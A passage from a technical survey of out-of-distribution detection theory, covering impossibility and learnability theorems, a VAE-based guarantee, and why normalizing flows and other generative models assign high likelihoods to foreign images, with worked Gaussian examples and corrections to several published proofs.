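The triangle inequality gives such a limit from a single calculation. A point in the ball of radius R around x₀ is at most R closer to a genuine centre than x₀ is, and at most R farther from a foreign centre. Substituting these extreme distances into the Gaussian formulas bounds the ratio for the whole ball, including any inputs an adversary chooses.

In the Gaussian example, let p_in be the standard Gaussian and let p_out have variance 4 in every coordinate. Genuine inputs lie about 55 from the origin. Within a ball of radius 10 around a point 100 from the origin, the log of p_in/p_out is at most −408, so a ten-class classifier's confidence there can be only negligibly above 10%. The same calculation gives no useful limit for a point 80 from the origin. The certificate also does not cover the shrunken Gaussian, which lies closer to the origin than genuine data, where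 p_in is much larger than p_out.

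## Guarantees that rest on keeping normal and unusual data apart

A certificate that a model has low confidence throughout a ball of inputs works only when the ball is far from the normal data. Other theorists also make this separation their main assumption. They need some assumption about where the unusual data comes from, because Lily Zhang and colleagues proved that without one, no score computed from a single input is guaranteed to do better than chance.

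### The blind spot of a single-input test

This result, their Proposition 1, requires the mild condition that the score φ(x) does not determine x for some set of scores with positive probability under P. The proof then constructs a distribution Q that differs from P but gives the same distribution of scores.

Drawing from P is equivalent to drawing a score from the distribution of φ(x) and then drawing x from the inputs with that score. Q keeps the first step and changes the second, so any rule based on the score flags both sources equally often. For example, if P gives A a probability of 0.6 and gives B and C 0.2 each, then B and C have the same likelihood, so a source that emits A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time produces the same distribution of likelihoods as P. For the standard Gaussian, inputs of equal likelihood form a sphere around the origin, and the source of absolute values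 draws only from the part of each sphere without negative coordinates.

A different score, the number of negative coordinates, detects the source of absolute values. It cannot detect the shrunken Gaussian, because shrinking an input leaves the signs of its coordinates unchanged.

The condition excludes scores that encode the whole input, for instance by interleaving the digits of all coordinates into one number. Using such a score does not help, because the user must still flag or accept x, and that decision is itself a score with two values. For any test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the draws from P that it accepts form a source that it never flags. The total variation between this source and P is only 0.05, but the test also never flags a source that repeats one accepted image, whose total variation from a continuous P is 1.

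The proposition proves that undetectable sources exist for every score, but it does not show that a user will ever meet one.

### What it means to learn a detector

Proposition 1 applies even when P is known. In practice a learner has only samples from P, so a guarantee must also cover learning errors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, sets up a framework for this by adapting probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many samples a classifier needs.

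A domain is a pair of sources, P and Q, together with the share π of test inputs that come from Q. A domain space is the set of domains that the learner might face. The learner knows this set but not which member it faces, and it trains only on samples from P. It returns a detector from a given hypothesis space, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. Fang and colleagues also require the detector to classify the genuine inputs, but without class labels and with every mistake counted equally, its risk is

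R = (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate) + π × (1 − power).

Detection is learnable if there is a single algorithm and a sequence ε(n), falling to zero, such that with n samples the algorithm's expected risk exceeds the lowest risk in the hypothesis space by at most ε(n) in every domain. Since π is unknown, the same must hold for every value of π. Fang and colleagues give a parallel definition with AUROC in place of risk.

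Because π is unknown, one necessary condition is that some detector comes close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the highest power that the hypothesis space allows. Otherwise, the best detector depends on π. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector that accepts everything up to 1 has no false alarms but misses half the foreign inputs. One that accepts only values below 0.5 catches every foreign input but flags half the genuine ones. If 10% of test inputs are foreign, the first has a risk of 0.05 and the second 0.45. If 90% are foreign, the risks are reversed. No detector is close to optimal in both cases, even with complete knowledge of P and Q.

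Overlap of this kind leads to the first impossibility theorems. Detection is not learnable under either risk or AUROC in the total space, which contains every possible domain. The Gaussian sources with fixed sign patterns, which average out to P, illustrate the AUROC result. A ranking designed for one pattern has an AUROC of nearly 1 against it, but any single ranking averages 0.5 across the patterns, no matter how many samples from P the learner has seen.

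Fang and colleagues then restrict the domain space to pairs that do not overlap. They still prove impossibility theorems, but these now require conditions on the hypothesis space. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, detection in this separate space is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Finiteness helps because a large enough network can memorise the training inputs and flag everything else, and with enough samples those inputs will include nearly everything that P produces. Digital images satisfy the condition, but an image with 3,072 values of 256 levels each has about 10^7,398 possible versions, so learnability in this sense does not imply that a realistic number of samples is enough.

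Fang and colleagues show that, when only finitely many distributions P are possible, detection is learnable if and only if the domains and the hypothesis space meet a compatibility condition. They also conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unusual images differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask whether a weaker definition of learnability would give more positive results. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, so one sample size must suffice for every domain in the space. Under the weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, the learner may draw as many samples as P requires, provided that it eventually stops.

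Suppose P is spread evenly over m widely separated points, and the learner accepts only points it has seen. About 3m samples bring the expected false-alarm rate down to 5%. Because this number grows with m, no single sample size works for every m. But the learner can tell when it has enough samples by measuring its false-alarm rate on fresh samples from P.

Even this weaker goal is impossible if the only assumption is that P and Q have disjoint supports. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1. For any point y in this interval, there is an alternative pair in which the genuine source is uniform on the interval except for a tiny gap around y, and the foreign source emits only y. If the gap has a width of one billionth, a million samples from P miss it with a probability of 99.9%, so the learner cannot tell whether its samples came from P or from the alternative genuine source. If it accepts y,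 it misses every foreign input in the alternative pair. Avoiding this for most choices of y requires flagging most points in the interval, and therefore most genuine inputs. The same problem arises with more samples if the gap is narrower.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove in this way that every learner has an expected risk of at least π(1 − π) on some pair with disjoint supports. Choosing y at random gives a stronger bound, because the learner then flags y with a probability practically equal to its false-alarm rate. Its average power is therefore no better than that of random flagging, and its worst-case risk is at least the smaller of π and 1 − π. A detector can achieve this bound by always accepting or always flagging, whichever has the lower risk.

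If the learner knew P exactly, disjoint supports would make detection trivial, because it could flag everything outside the support of P. But the learner cannot determine the exact support from a finite sample.

The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had proposed that their necessary condition is sufficient when the hypothesis space is simple enough for ordinary classification, which means that it has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the detectors in the space can label in every possible way. Here the detectors only need to accept the whole interval except one point. No such detector can flag two points, so the VC dimension is 1, and for each pair one of them makes practically no errors. Detection is still not learnable. (Garov and Chaudhuri move the probability from the gap to a separate point, which their printed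 detectors then wrongly flag. Spreading it over the rest of the interval avoids the problem.)

They then add further assumptions to disjoint supports, with the results in the table.

| Further assumption | Learnable with a sample size that depends on P | Learnable with one sample size for all P |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the support of P has bounded diameter |
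| Hölder-continuous density for P or for Q | Yes | Only if the support of P has bounded diameter |
| Convex support for P, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex support and a density for P | Yes | No, even with bounded diameter |

### A gap between the supports

Garov and Chaudhuri derive their learners from the principle that a learner should accept an input only if it is not foreign in any domain that could have produced the training inputs. Such a learner never accepts a foreign input, so its only possible errors are false alarms.

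A simpler version accepts every point within τ of a training input. If the supports are more than τ apart, it rejects every foreign input, so its power is 100% from the first training input onwards. The false-alarm rate falls as the balls of radius τ around the training inputs cover more of P.

To find out how many samples this takes, suppose that the support of P has a diameter of less than R in n dimensions. It fits in a ball of radius R around any of its points, and M = (2√n R/τ)^n small cubes of side τ/√n cover that ball. Each cube has a diagonal of τ, so a single training input in a cube makes the learner accept the whole cube. Cubes with probability below ε/M can be ignored, since together they hold less than ε. A cube with more probability than this receives none of N samples with probability at most e^(−εN/M). Adding up these probabilities over at most M cubes shows that the false-alarm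 rate exceeds ε with probability at most M e^(−εN/M). Setting this equal to δ gives

N = (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

(The paper prints ln(M/ε), which agrees only when ε = δ.)

#### Growth with dimension

For a fixed dimension n, M grows polynomially with 1/ε, but it grows faster than exponentially with n. Garov and Chaudhuri call M polynomial, which is true only of its dependence on 1/ε. The table is for a diameter of 1 and a gap of 0.25. Its third column gives the number of samples that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

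| Dimensions | Cubes | Samples that suffice | Samples with which every learner fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 2,660 | 580,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 7.6 × 10¹⁶ | 341 |
| 3,072 | 10⁸¹³¹ | 3.5 × 10⁸¹³⁶ | 10⁹²⁴ |

The last column shows that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. This bound comes from another theorem by Garov and Chaudhuri, a version of the "no free lunch" theorem of learning theory. Suppose that any 2N points in a set of 3N could be the genuine ones, with the remaining N foreign. A learner with N samples has seen at most half of the genuine points and cannot tell the rest from foreign ones. For some such split, its expected risk is at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2, which is 0.25 when half the test inputs are foreign. A ball of diameter 1 can hold at least 2^n points more than 0.25 apart, so 2^n/3 samples are too few.

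These figures assume that genuine data might fill all the dimensions. Only cubes that contain genuine data matter, so the learner needs far fewer samples if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. For a flat two-dimensional sheet in the 3,072-dimensional space, 20,000 samples suffice, as in the first row, even if the learner does not know where the sheet is.

The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lacks such structure, because its support is the whole space and leaves no gap. A detector can still score an input by its distance to the nearest training input. Two genuine draws lie about 78 apart, and even with a million training inputs, the nearest one to a new draw is about 74 away. To accept most genuine inputs, the detector therefore has to accept anything within about 75 of a training input. Draws from the shrunken Gaussian are only about 70 from their nearest training input, so the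 detector accepts practically all of them. It also fails on the source of absolute values. The distribution of the distance from a fixed point to a random Gaussian draw depends only on the point's length, which taking absolute values does not change, so on average over training sets the detector flags this source exactly as often as genuine data.

### Smooth densities and convex supports

Assuming a gap is a strong assumption, since foreign data may come arbitrarily close to genuine data. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a smoothness assumption can replace it. A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · d(x, y)^γ for known constants C and γ, where d(x, y) is the distance between x and y.

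Because the supports are disjoint, the density of Q is zero at every genuine input. If the density is also smooth in this sense, it must be small near those inputs. The learner divides space into small cells and accepts every cell that contains a training input. Each accepted cell may hold some foreign probability, but the total shrinks to zero as the cells get smaller.

If the density of P is smooth instead, it must be small near every foreign input, so the learner accepts only cells that contain enough training inputs. Suppose the density is triangular on the interval from 0 to 1, with a peak of 2 in the middle and a slope of 4 on each side. The learner is given only the slope limit and divides the line into cells of width 0.05. The density is zero at a foreign point, so it is at most 0.2 anywhere in the same cell, and the cell holds at most 1% of the genuine probability. A learner that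 accepts only cells with more than 1.25% of the training inputs will therefore reject every such cell once it has enough samples. If the grid starts at 0, it flags only the two outermost cells, which together hold 1% of the genuine inputs.

This learner is Bishop's rule with a histogram as the density estimate. Here the rule has guaranteed power against every permitted Q, even when foreign data are not uniform. The guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the density can change, and the number of cells again grows exponentially with the dimension.

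If the support of P is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex set that includes them all. The learner accepts inputs in the hull and flags all others, so it never misses a foreign input. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest training input, and if P has a density, the expected false-alarm rate with N training inputs is 2/(N + 1), which is 5% for N = 39.

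In two dimensions, nearly all of P's probability may lie on the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the learner flags almost every new genuine input. If P has a density, the edge has zero probability and the false-alarm rate falls to zero as the sample grows. However, a density concentrated in a thin ring near the edge can make the sample needed for a low rate arbitrarily large, so no single sample size works for every P.

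High dimension has a similar effect even when the distribution is ordinary. Restricting the standard Gaussian to a ball of radius 60 removes practically none of its probability and makes everything outside the ball a possible foreign input. A new draw x can lie in the hull only if some training input extends at least as far as x in the direction of x. For a draw of typical length, a given training input does so with probability about 10^−669. With a million training inputs, the learner would therefore flag practically every genuine input, even though the theorem guarantees success in the limit.

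### A guarantee for variational autoencoders

None of these learners uses a generative model. In *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) prove a guarantee for VAEs that relies on a weaker kind of separation than a gap between supports. Let μ(x) and σ(x) be the mean and standard deviation of the code that the encoder produces for an image x, and let x̂ be the decoder's reconstruction. Huang and colleagues argue that evidence from the two networks can cancel out in the likelihood, since a foreign image may have an unusual code but a good reconstruction, or the reverse. They therefore examine the codes and the reconstructions separately, an approach they call the likelihood path principle.

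#### Separation of most of the data

A nearly essential support of a distribution is any part of its support that holds at least 1 − ε of the probability. The essential distance between P and Q is the largest possible distance between such a part of P's support and such a part of Q's. Two Gaussians with means of −6 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1 both have the whole line as their support, so the distance between their supports is zero. Removing everything more than three standard deviations from each mean discards about 0.3% of each distribution's probability and leaves two parts that are 6 apart, so the essential distance is at least 6 when ε is 0.3%.

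The definition can capture differences that the likelihood misses. For example, P can be a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, and the second source can be the absolute values of the coordinates of draws from P. The likelihood has the same distribution under both sources. However, a typical draw from P is about 39 away from the nearest point without negative coordinates, and the essential distance between the sources is at least 36 after setting aside about 0.1% of P.

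#### The theorem

The theorem also limits how much the two networks can distort distances. The decoder is Lipschitz with constant L if the distance between two reconstructions is at most L times the distance between their codes. The encoder is co-Lipschitz with degrees (K, k) if, for any ball of codes, the inputs that map into it lie in a region whose diameter is at most K times the ball's diameter, plus k. Such an encoder cannot give nearby codes to inputs that are very far apart.

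Let ρ be the largest distance between any genuine input and its reconstruction, and let m be an essential distance between P and Q that is greater than 2ρ. To reach this distance, suppose one must set aside a share ε_P of P and ε_Q of Q. Theorem 3.8 assumes that the encoder is co-Lipschitz, or else that the decoder is Lipschitz with L ≤ K. It states that for a random genuine input x and a random foreign input y, with probability at least 1 − (ε_P + ε_Q), one of two things happens. Either the codes are far apart,

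||μ(x) − μ(y)|| ≥ (m − k)/K and ||σ(x) − σ(y)|| ≥ (m − k)/K,

or the VAE reconstructs the foreign input badly,

d(y, ŷ) ≥ (1 − L/(2K)) m − ρ + kL/(2K),

where d is the distance between images.

The proof supports a weaker result than the theorem states. It bounds the distance between the pairs (μ, σ) taken together, not the means and the standard deviations separately. An encoder that gives every image the same σ can satisfy the theorem's assumptions but violate its conclusion. The proof for the reconstruction error starts from one pair of distant inputs with nearby codes, but the theorem is about nearly all pairs.

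A sound version needs only a Lipschitz decoder and the triangle inequality. If x and y are at least m apart, then

d(y, ŷ) ≥ d(y, x) − d(x, x̂) − d(x̂, ŷ) ≥ m − ρ − L ||μ(x) − μ(y)||.

For example, let m = 10, ρ = 2 and L = 1. Any foreign image whose code lies within 4 of a genuine code then has a reconstruction error of at least 4, twice the largest error for genuine images. This version needs no assumption about the encoder, but it can't guarantee detection when the margin is too small. With m = 5 and the same ρ and L, a foreign image whose code is 2 away from a genuine one might have an error of only 1, which is within the normal range.

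#### From the theorem to the detector

Comparing a new code with all genuine codes would be slow, so Huang and colleagues use three numbers for each image: its reconstruction error and the lengths of μ(x) and σ(x). They argue that a code far from the genuine ones must have an unusual length, because they observed that genuine codes lie close to a sphere. But two points on the same sphere can be far apart. For example, an encoder that copies its input is co-Lipschitz with K = 1 and k = 0. With this encoder, codes from the source of absolute values are at least 36 away from nearly all genuine codes, but their lengths have the same distribution as those of genuine codes. The guarantee therefore fails for the three numbers.

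In the experiments, a standard outlier detector learns which combinations of the three numbers are usual in the training data. The table gives AUROCs for single images and includes DoSE, a method by Morningstar and colleagues that combines several statistics of a generative model in a similar way.

| Training set | Foreign set | VAE likelihood bound | DoSE | Likelihood path, one VAE | Likelihood path, two VAEs |
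|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mirrored | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

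The method uses the same small VAE as likelihood regret but scores higher on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and it matches methods built on much larger models. It does worst on mirrored photographs, which differ little from the originals. This is consistent with detection depending on the margin m, but it does not test the theorem, because Huang and colleagues did not measure most of the constants.

Huang and colleagues checked reconstruction errors on held-out genuine images and found them small. This supports a low value of ρ, although no sample can establish the largest error that P might produce. The margin m and the shares ε_P and ε_Q depend on the unknown source Q, so they are assumptions. K, k and L describe the trained networks, but they did not estimate these constants either. They say the constants are difficult to check and that it is unclear how to enforce them during training.

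They did use the constants to guide the design. An encoder that maps images to far fewer coordinates can give very different images the same code, so it may not be co-Lipschitz for any useful K and k. A large code helps with this, but a small one tends to keep the decoder's L low. The version with two VAEs therefore takes the code lengths from a VAE with a large code (1,000 coordinates, for example) and the reconstruction error from a VAE whose code has only one or two coordinates. In the table, this clearly improves on the single VAE only for upside-down photographs.

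### A pessimistic and an optimistic reading

Fang and colleagues read their theorems as a warning that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". They recommend different algorithms for different settings, each with conditions under which it can succeed. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson about comparing detection scores. Every score has more power against some sources of out-of-distribution data at the expense of less power against others, so a ranking of scores means little until researchers agree on which sources matter.

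Garov and Chaudhuri think that detection "may not be as impossible in theory as previously thought". Several of the negative results no longer hold once the sample size may depend on P, and they find it plausible that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between the sources. They give the example of ImageNet with ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Huang and colleagues value guarantees because nobody can test a detector on every source it might meet. They consider even a theorem with unknown constants useful, because it identifies what makes detection hard.

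The two readings differ mainly over how much weight to give the worst case. In all the learnability results, an adversary may choose the pair of sources after seeing the algorithm, and Garov and Chaudhuri point out that no such adversary selects the benchmarks. They suggest studying the average risk over a range of plausible pairs instead. In the interval example, the learner fails because the foreign point might be anywhere. Averaging could help there, but only if the plausible pairs make some positions much more likely than others. When all positions are equally likely, the average power is still no better than chance. They also suggest judging test inputs in batches, which would help in the same example because a source that emits only one point can be detected as soon as that point repeats.

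## Are high likelihoods on foreign data a learning error?

Many of the learnability theorems assume that genuine and foreign data have separate supports. If CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers do, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number, and the high likelihoods that Glow gave house numbers in 2018 are learning errors. Alternatively, house numbers may have high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution but lie in a region so small that samples almost never land there. Better models could remove the high likelihoods only if they are learning errors.

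### The case for error

Lily Zhang and colleagues argue that the high likelihoods are a learning error by considering the alternative, that house numbers have high true density. This is possible only if the supports of the two sources overlap, and by their Proposition 2, no test can then separate the sources perfectly. A test that flags the inputs in a region A has false-alarm rate P(A) and misses a share 1 − Q(A) of foreign inputs. These two error rates sum to 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)), which by the definition of total variation is at least 1 − TV(P, Q), whatever region is chosen.

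As printed, the proposition is slightly too strong. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q always produces 0.5. Q lies inside the support of P, yet a test that flags only the value 0.5 makes no errors. The result holds when both sources have densities, or when both are discrete and share some inputs.

Zhang and colleagues find it implausible that no method could perfectly separate house numbers from CIFAR-10, but even if none could, the unavoidable error can be far too small to notice. In the Gaussian example, the source of absolute values lies entirely inside the support of P, yet the two error rates can sum to as little as 2^−3,072.

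Their second argument is that when the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect better than a perfect one. A model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other ranking has a higher AUROC against Q. The perfect model does worse unless p ranks inputs equally well, as it does in the three-input example.

For the shrunken Gaussian, the ratio p/q grows with distance from the origin, so its integral is finite only over a bounded region, such as the ball of radius 60 that contains practically all of P. A model with density proportional to p/q in that ball puts most of its probability near the edge, and KL(P||P_θ) is about 301 nats, or 0.14 bits per dimension. This model has an AUROC of practically 1, compared with practically 0 for the perfect model.

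Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the effect with images. They treated a published Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true distribution, so they knew the true density exactly. They drew 40,000 samples from it, trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs, and used CelebA faces as foreign data. On fresh samples the smaller model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the true density, so KL(P||P_θ) was about 470 nats per image. Yet the smaller model's likelihoods separated the samples from the faces slightly better than the true likelihoods did, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96, because its errors had lowered the likelihoods of the faces more than those of the samples.

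The gain is small and comes from one foreign dataset, but it confirms that the effect can occur. It is less clear whether the effect counts against overlapping supports. If a wrong model does better in this way, its errors happen to approximate division by q. This is odd but not contradictory, and anyone who doubts that better density models must detect better can accept it.

If the supports are disjoint, the oddity disappears, because Bishop's rule makes no errors with a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues consider this the reasonable assumption, because they would not expect to draw an image of a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

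### How little error is enough

If the models are wrong about house numbers, it may seem strange that they generate convincing images and never generate house numbers. The earlier model with 1% foreign probability shows how this can happen, and the argument works for any weight ε. Let r be the density of a foreign source R, and let the model be

p_θ(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε r(x).

For every x, p_θ(x) ≥ (1 − ε) p(x), so ln(p(x)/p_θ(x)) ≤ −ln(1 − ε). Averaging over P gives KL(P||P_θ) ≤ −ln(1 − ε). Also, p_θ(x) ≥ ε r(x), so ln p_θ(x) ≥ ln r(x) + ln ε.

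With ε = 10⁻⁹, the divergence is about a billionth of a nat, and the model draws from R about once in a billion samples. Yet its log-likelihood on foreign inputs is at most 20.7 nats below that of a perfect model of R. Foreign inputs therefore have higher log-likelihoods on average than genuine ones whenever H(P) exceeds H(R) by more than 20.7 nats, or 0.01 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-sized image.

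If the shrunken Gaussian in the Gaussian example is instead centred at a point 200 from the origin, its draws score about 19,700 nats below genuine inputs under the perfect model, so Bishop's rule catches all of them. Under the mixture, they score at least 303 nats above genuine inputs on average, and the rule catches practically none. A held-out test could not distinguish the two models, because with 10,000 test inputs the average log-likelihood has a standard error of 0.39 nats, hundreds of millions of times the mixture's error.

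Zhang and colleagues give a discrete version. Suppose P is uniform over a million images, and the model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 10,000 foreign images and the rest evenly over the genuine ones. Each foreign image then has probability 10⁻⁶ and each genuine one 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so the model ranks foreign images above genuine ones, though its average log-likelihood on genuine images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the ranking, and the average falls by 0.0001 nats.

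They suspect that smooth images, such as house numbers, have a much smaller support than textured photographs, because many more pixel combinations produce a texture than a smooth surface. For example, only about 17 million of the roughly 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-size images are a single colour. This account relies on the same entropy difference as the entropic explanation. The learning error puts a little probability on the foreign images, and the density there is high because these images have low entropy.

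Good held-out likelihood limits how much probability the model gives to foreign regions. If a region has probability zero under P and δ under the model, Jensen's inequality gives KL(P||P_θ) ≥ −ln(1 − δ). A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore limits δ to about 1%. It does not limit the density there, because the region can be arbitrarily small. For the smaller Glow, whose divergence was 470 nats, the limit on δ is too close to 1 to be useful, and samples give more information. If 10,000 generated images include no house number, the model's probability of producing one is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

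### What flows learn from images

The mixture proves that a tiny error is enough, but it does not explain why training would produce that error on images of house numbers. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) looked for the cause in the inductive biases of flows, the preferences built in by their architecture and training procedure.

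They first prove that the training data alone cannot determine the answer. Given a bounded density and a finite training set, they draw balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half the probability. They keep the density unchanged inside the balls and move all the remaining probability into tiny regions around any chosen foreign images. The training likelihood stays the same, and the foreign densities can be as high as one likes. (The new density is zero at almost every held-out image, so a held-out test would expose it. The mixture passes that test too.)

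They then examined the layers of RealNVP, a flow that preceded Glow. In each layer, the network sees the copied pixels while the others are masked. The layer adds a shift t to each masked pixel x and multiplies the result by e^s. The volume term is the sum of the s values, so training favours large s. But large s makes the codes long, and therefore improbable under the Gaussian, unless x + t is close to zero. The network therefore has to predict the masked pixel with −t. An image gets a high likelihood whenever the network can predict its masked pixels from the visible ones.

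If the network predicts every pixel of one image with half the error it makes on another, s can be larger by ln 2 in each coordinate. Over 3,072 coordinates, this can add 2,129 nats, almost the whole log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 reported in 2018.

Kirichenko and colleagues found two ways in which the networks make such predictions for images unlike any in the training set:

- The standard mask is a checkerboard, so each masked pixel has visible neighbours, usually of similar colour. A RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing predicted the masked pixels of MNIST digits well, though it had never seen a digit.
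- Layers also pass information to each other. With a mask that hides the top or bottom half of the image in turn, the first layer predicted poorly, but the second and third reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. No network trained on clothing could guess half a digit from the other half, so the first layer must have stored information about one half in the other.

Kirichenko and colleagues made both shortcuts harder by forcing the networks to pass their information through a narrow layer of 10, 50 or 100 numbers. As the layer became narrower, the likelihood of digits dropped while that of clothing stayed about the same, and clothing now scored higher than digits. For networks trained on CelebA, the same change narrowed the gap between house numbers and faces, but house numbers still scored slightly higher.

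In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ models explicitly to give one foreign dataset low likelihoods, using Fashion-MNIST as genuine data and MNIST as foreign data. They trained five models with this objective and five with the ordinary one. The new objective raised the AUROC from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So the architecture can represent models that fit the clothing images nearly as well and do not reverse the ranking, but ordinary training does not find them.

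This is good evidence that the learner, more than the data, determines the density a model assigns to digits. But the remedy generalizes poorly. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, the model separated those two datasets but still gave SVHN about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10.

Their account of layers and masks applies to one type of flow, but PixelCNN and VAEs show reversals too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report a similar bias in the Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often accurately restored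 texture images to which they had added noise, even though it had not trained on that collection.

### Models that fit better and detect worse

Li and colleagues also accept the conclusion that Zhang and colleagues consider implausible. They argue that fitting the true density and detecting foreign data are different goals, and that progress on one can harm the other.

They illustrate this with a one-dimensional example. Genuine data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data from one with mean 2 and the same variance. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and adjustable mean μ. The best fit is μ = 0, but detection is best in the limit as μ goes to minus infinity, where the model's divergence from the distribution of genuine data also becomes infinite.

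A small error in the model's mean gives most of the improvement in detection. The AUROC rises from 0.86 at μ = 0 to 0.92 at μ = −1, where the divergence is only half a nat, and hardly rises as μ decreases further. At μ = 1 the divergence is also half a nat, but the AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. Two models with the same divergence, the quantity that training minimises, can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect foreign data. Moving the mean away from the foreign data helps, but choosing that direction requires knowing where the foreign data are.

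Li and colleagues report the same conflict in real features. They took the features that ResNet-50, an image classifier, computes for ImageNet, and modelled them with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance. They then changed the covariance step by step from the one estimated on training data to the identity matrix. The likelihood of held-out ImageNet features fell at every step, while the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD, photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, rose. They also trained RealNVP models of different sizes on CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as foreign data. The models with the lowest held-out likelihoods detected poorly, but the AUROC did not rise steadily with likelihood and eventually fell. (Järve and colleagues had mostly concluded the opposite.)

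Which errors help detection depends on the foreign source. Li and colleagues restricted a Gaussian-based detector to the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from one foreign dataset. Across four classifiers, this raised the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of the classifiers, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

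The one-dimensional example and the experiments don't settle whether the supports overlap in practice. In the example they overlap by construction, since both Gaussians cover the whole line, and the experiments compare imperfect models with each other. Even if the supports are disjoint, so that a perfect model would detect every out-of-distribution input, a learned model can improve its average log-likelihood under P while its density estimates get worse where P has no probability.

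Li and colleagues also describe a problem that even a perfect fit would not solve. For example, a collection might contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. A user who wants to detect other animals would not want dogs to look a hundred times more suspicious than cats. The dogs' low probabilities are correct, but the model describes the data in more detail than the user needs.

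### Replies to the charge of error

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density-based detection can fail even with a perfect model, because densities depend on the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot give positive density to a point outside the support. Each side is right under its own assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is positive everywhere, and their outliers are the rare inputs outside a chosen region that holds, say, 95% of the probability of P, so these outliers come from P itself.

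The distribution of real photographs may satisfy the assumption of positive density and still make house numbers improbable. Suppose every genuine photograph carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level. Every possible image then has positive density. If a house number differs from every noise-free genuine photograph by a root mean square of at least 30 levels per coordinate, its log-density is at least 3,072 × 30²/2, or about 1.4 million nats, below the peak log-density of the noise. In theory, some change of coordinates could still raise the house number's density above that of genuine images, but converting stored brightness to light intensity changed the difference between two images' scores by only about 1,160 nats. A high model likelihood for the house number would therefore be a gross error even though the supports overlap completely.

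Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropic explanation has a similar limit. The entropy of a discrete image of this size is at most 3,072 × ln 256, about 17,000 nats, so it cannot exceed a divergence of more than a million nats. Their explanation therefore applies to a perfect model only if P gives house numbers non-negligible probability.

That weight could be extremely small, because the mixture argument applies to the true distribution as well as to the model. Suppose the entropy of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of house numbers by 2,290 nats, the size of the 2018 gap. A perfect model would then give house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images if house numbers made up more than about one in 10^994 of the images the CIFAR-10 source produces. No dataset could distinguish that share from zero. Even if the share were one in a billion, a training set of 50,000 images would contain no house numbers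 more than 99.99% of the time.

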